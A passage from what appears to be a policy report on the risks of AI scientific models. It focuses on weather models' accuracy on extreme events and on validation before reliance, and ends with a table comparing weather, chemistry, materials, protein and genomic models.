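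The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Biegert and colleagues measure how good a forecast could be after correcting its consistent errors, while Zhang and colleagues measure the forecast as the model produces it. If a model always forecasts 38 degrees when the temperature will reach 41, its raw forecast is badly wrong, but someone who knows about the error can correct it. However, Biegert and colleagues based their correction on outcomes from the same year as the test, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of their test that selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and the physical model still did better.

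Experiments with missing training data point to the cause. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) tested versions of the FourCastNet weather model trained without any strong tropical cyclones, or without those from one ocean basin. The model could not extrapolate from weak storms to the strongest ones, but it had some success when its training data included strong storms from another basin. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, draws a hopeful conclusion from this kind of result, since an event that is new to one region may resemble past events in another. GraphCast did predict Dubai's 2024 rainfall well, although it was unprecedented there, but events with no precedent anywhere remain a problem.

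No single model is best for every hazard. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models and one physical model reproduced the physical structure of the weather in 820 extreme events from 2022 to 2025. Among the AI models, GraphCast best captured the warm core of tropical cyclones, while Aurora was better on the winds around the centre. Two forecasts of one storm had similar errors on ordinary measures, but their scores for physical structure differed by almost ten points out of 100. A weather service that chose a model by its average score might therefore choose the wrong one for the hazard it faces.

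### Validation before reliance

A missed warning can do serious harm without anyone misusing the model. Suppose an evacuation costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 if a storm hits. Officials should order it whenever the chance of a hit is above 1 in 20, or 5%. If the true chance is 10% but the model gives 3%, they won't order it, and the expected loss will be 2, twice the cost of evacuating.

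A severe harm from deliberate misuse of a weather model is much harder to describe. A military planner or a criminal could use a better forecast to choose when to act, but good forecasts are already free. A 1977 treaty bans hostile uses of techniques that modify the environment, but a forecasting model does not modify it. Restricting access would mostly hurt countries that cannot afford a supercomputer but could run a model like Sonny-ENS, which makes a 15-day forecast with 51 members in 69 seconds on a single chip.

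Whoever uses a forecast to issue warnings should therefore have the main responsibility for validating the model before relying on it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, likewise considers rigorous verification essential before AI products go into operational use. According to its *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction*, WMO is also preparing a comparison of AI and physical forecasts that could support future standards. The comparison will pay particular attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect, and will avoid testing models on data they were trained on.

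Existing institutions can apply such standards. Governments generally make a national weather service responsible for official warnings, and WMO (2025) reaffirmed the importance of these services as the "single official and authoritative voice". A service can keep a physical model running alongside the AI ones, test both on local extremes, and leave the final decision to a forecaster. Private apps are harder to hold to these standards, since anyone can now run a good model cheaply and publish the results. A government could require a private provider to publish how accurately it has forecast extremes before selling forecasts to hospitals or power companies. That requirement would depend on how customers use the forecast, not on the model's training compute.

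### The five fields compared

Chemistry is the only one of the three fields where concern about deliberate misuse has already influenced policy, as it has in biology. Unlike some biological agents, however, chemical agents are not contagious. The table compares all three fields with protein and genomic models.

| Field | Severe harm alleged | Could it spread by contagion? | Public evidence | Usual tests | Existing controls |
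|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein models | Design of dangerous proteins or changes to biological agents | In some cases | Expert ratings of published tools, benchmarks on harmless tasks | Mutation and structure benchmarks, assessments on paper | Treaty ban without an inspection body, DNA screening rules for US federal grantees |
| Genomic models | Design of dangerous biological agents | In some cases | As for protein models, with weak results on viruses left out of training | Prediction of DNA changes, quality of generated sequences | As for protein models |
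| Chemistry models | Design of toxic compounds | No | The 2022 commentary, warnings from expert bodies | Property and reaction benchmarks, hazard questions for language models | Treaty ban with inspections, controls on precursors |
| Materials models | Better materials for weapons programmes | No | No account of severe harm behind any of the main rules | Stability checked against quantum-mechanical calculations | Export controls on sensitive materials and know-how |
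| Weather models | Missed or false warnings | No | Several AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind | Comparison with physical forecasts and actual weather | National weather services' responsibility for warnings, WMO standards in preparation |
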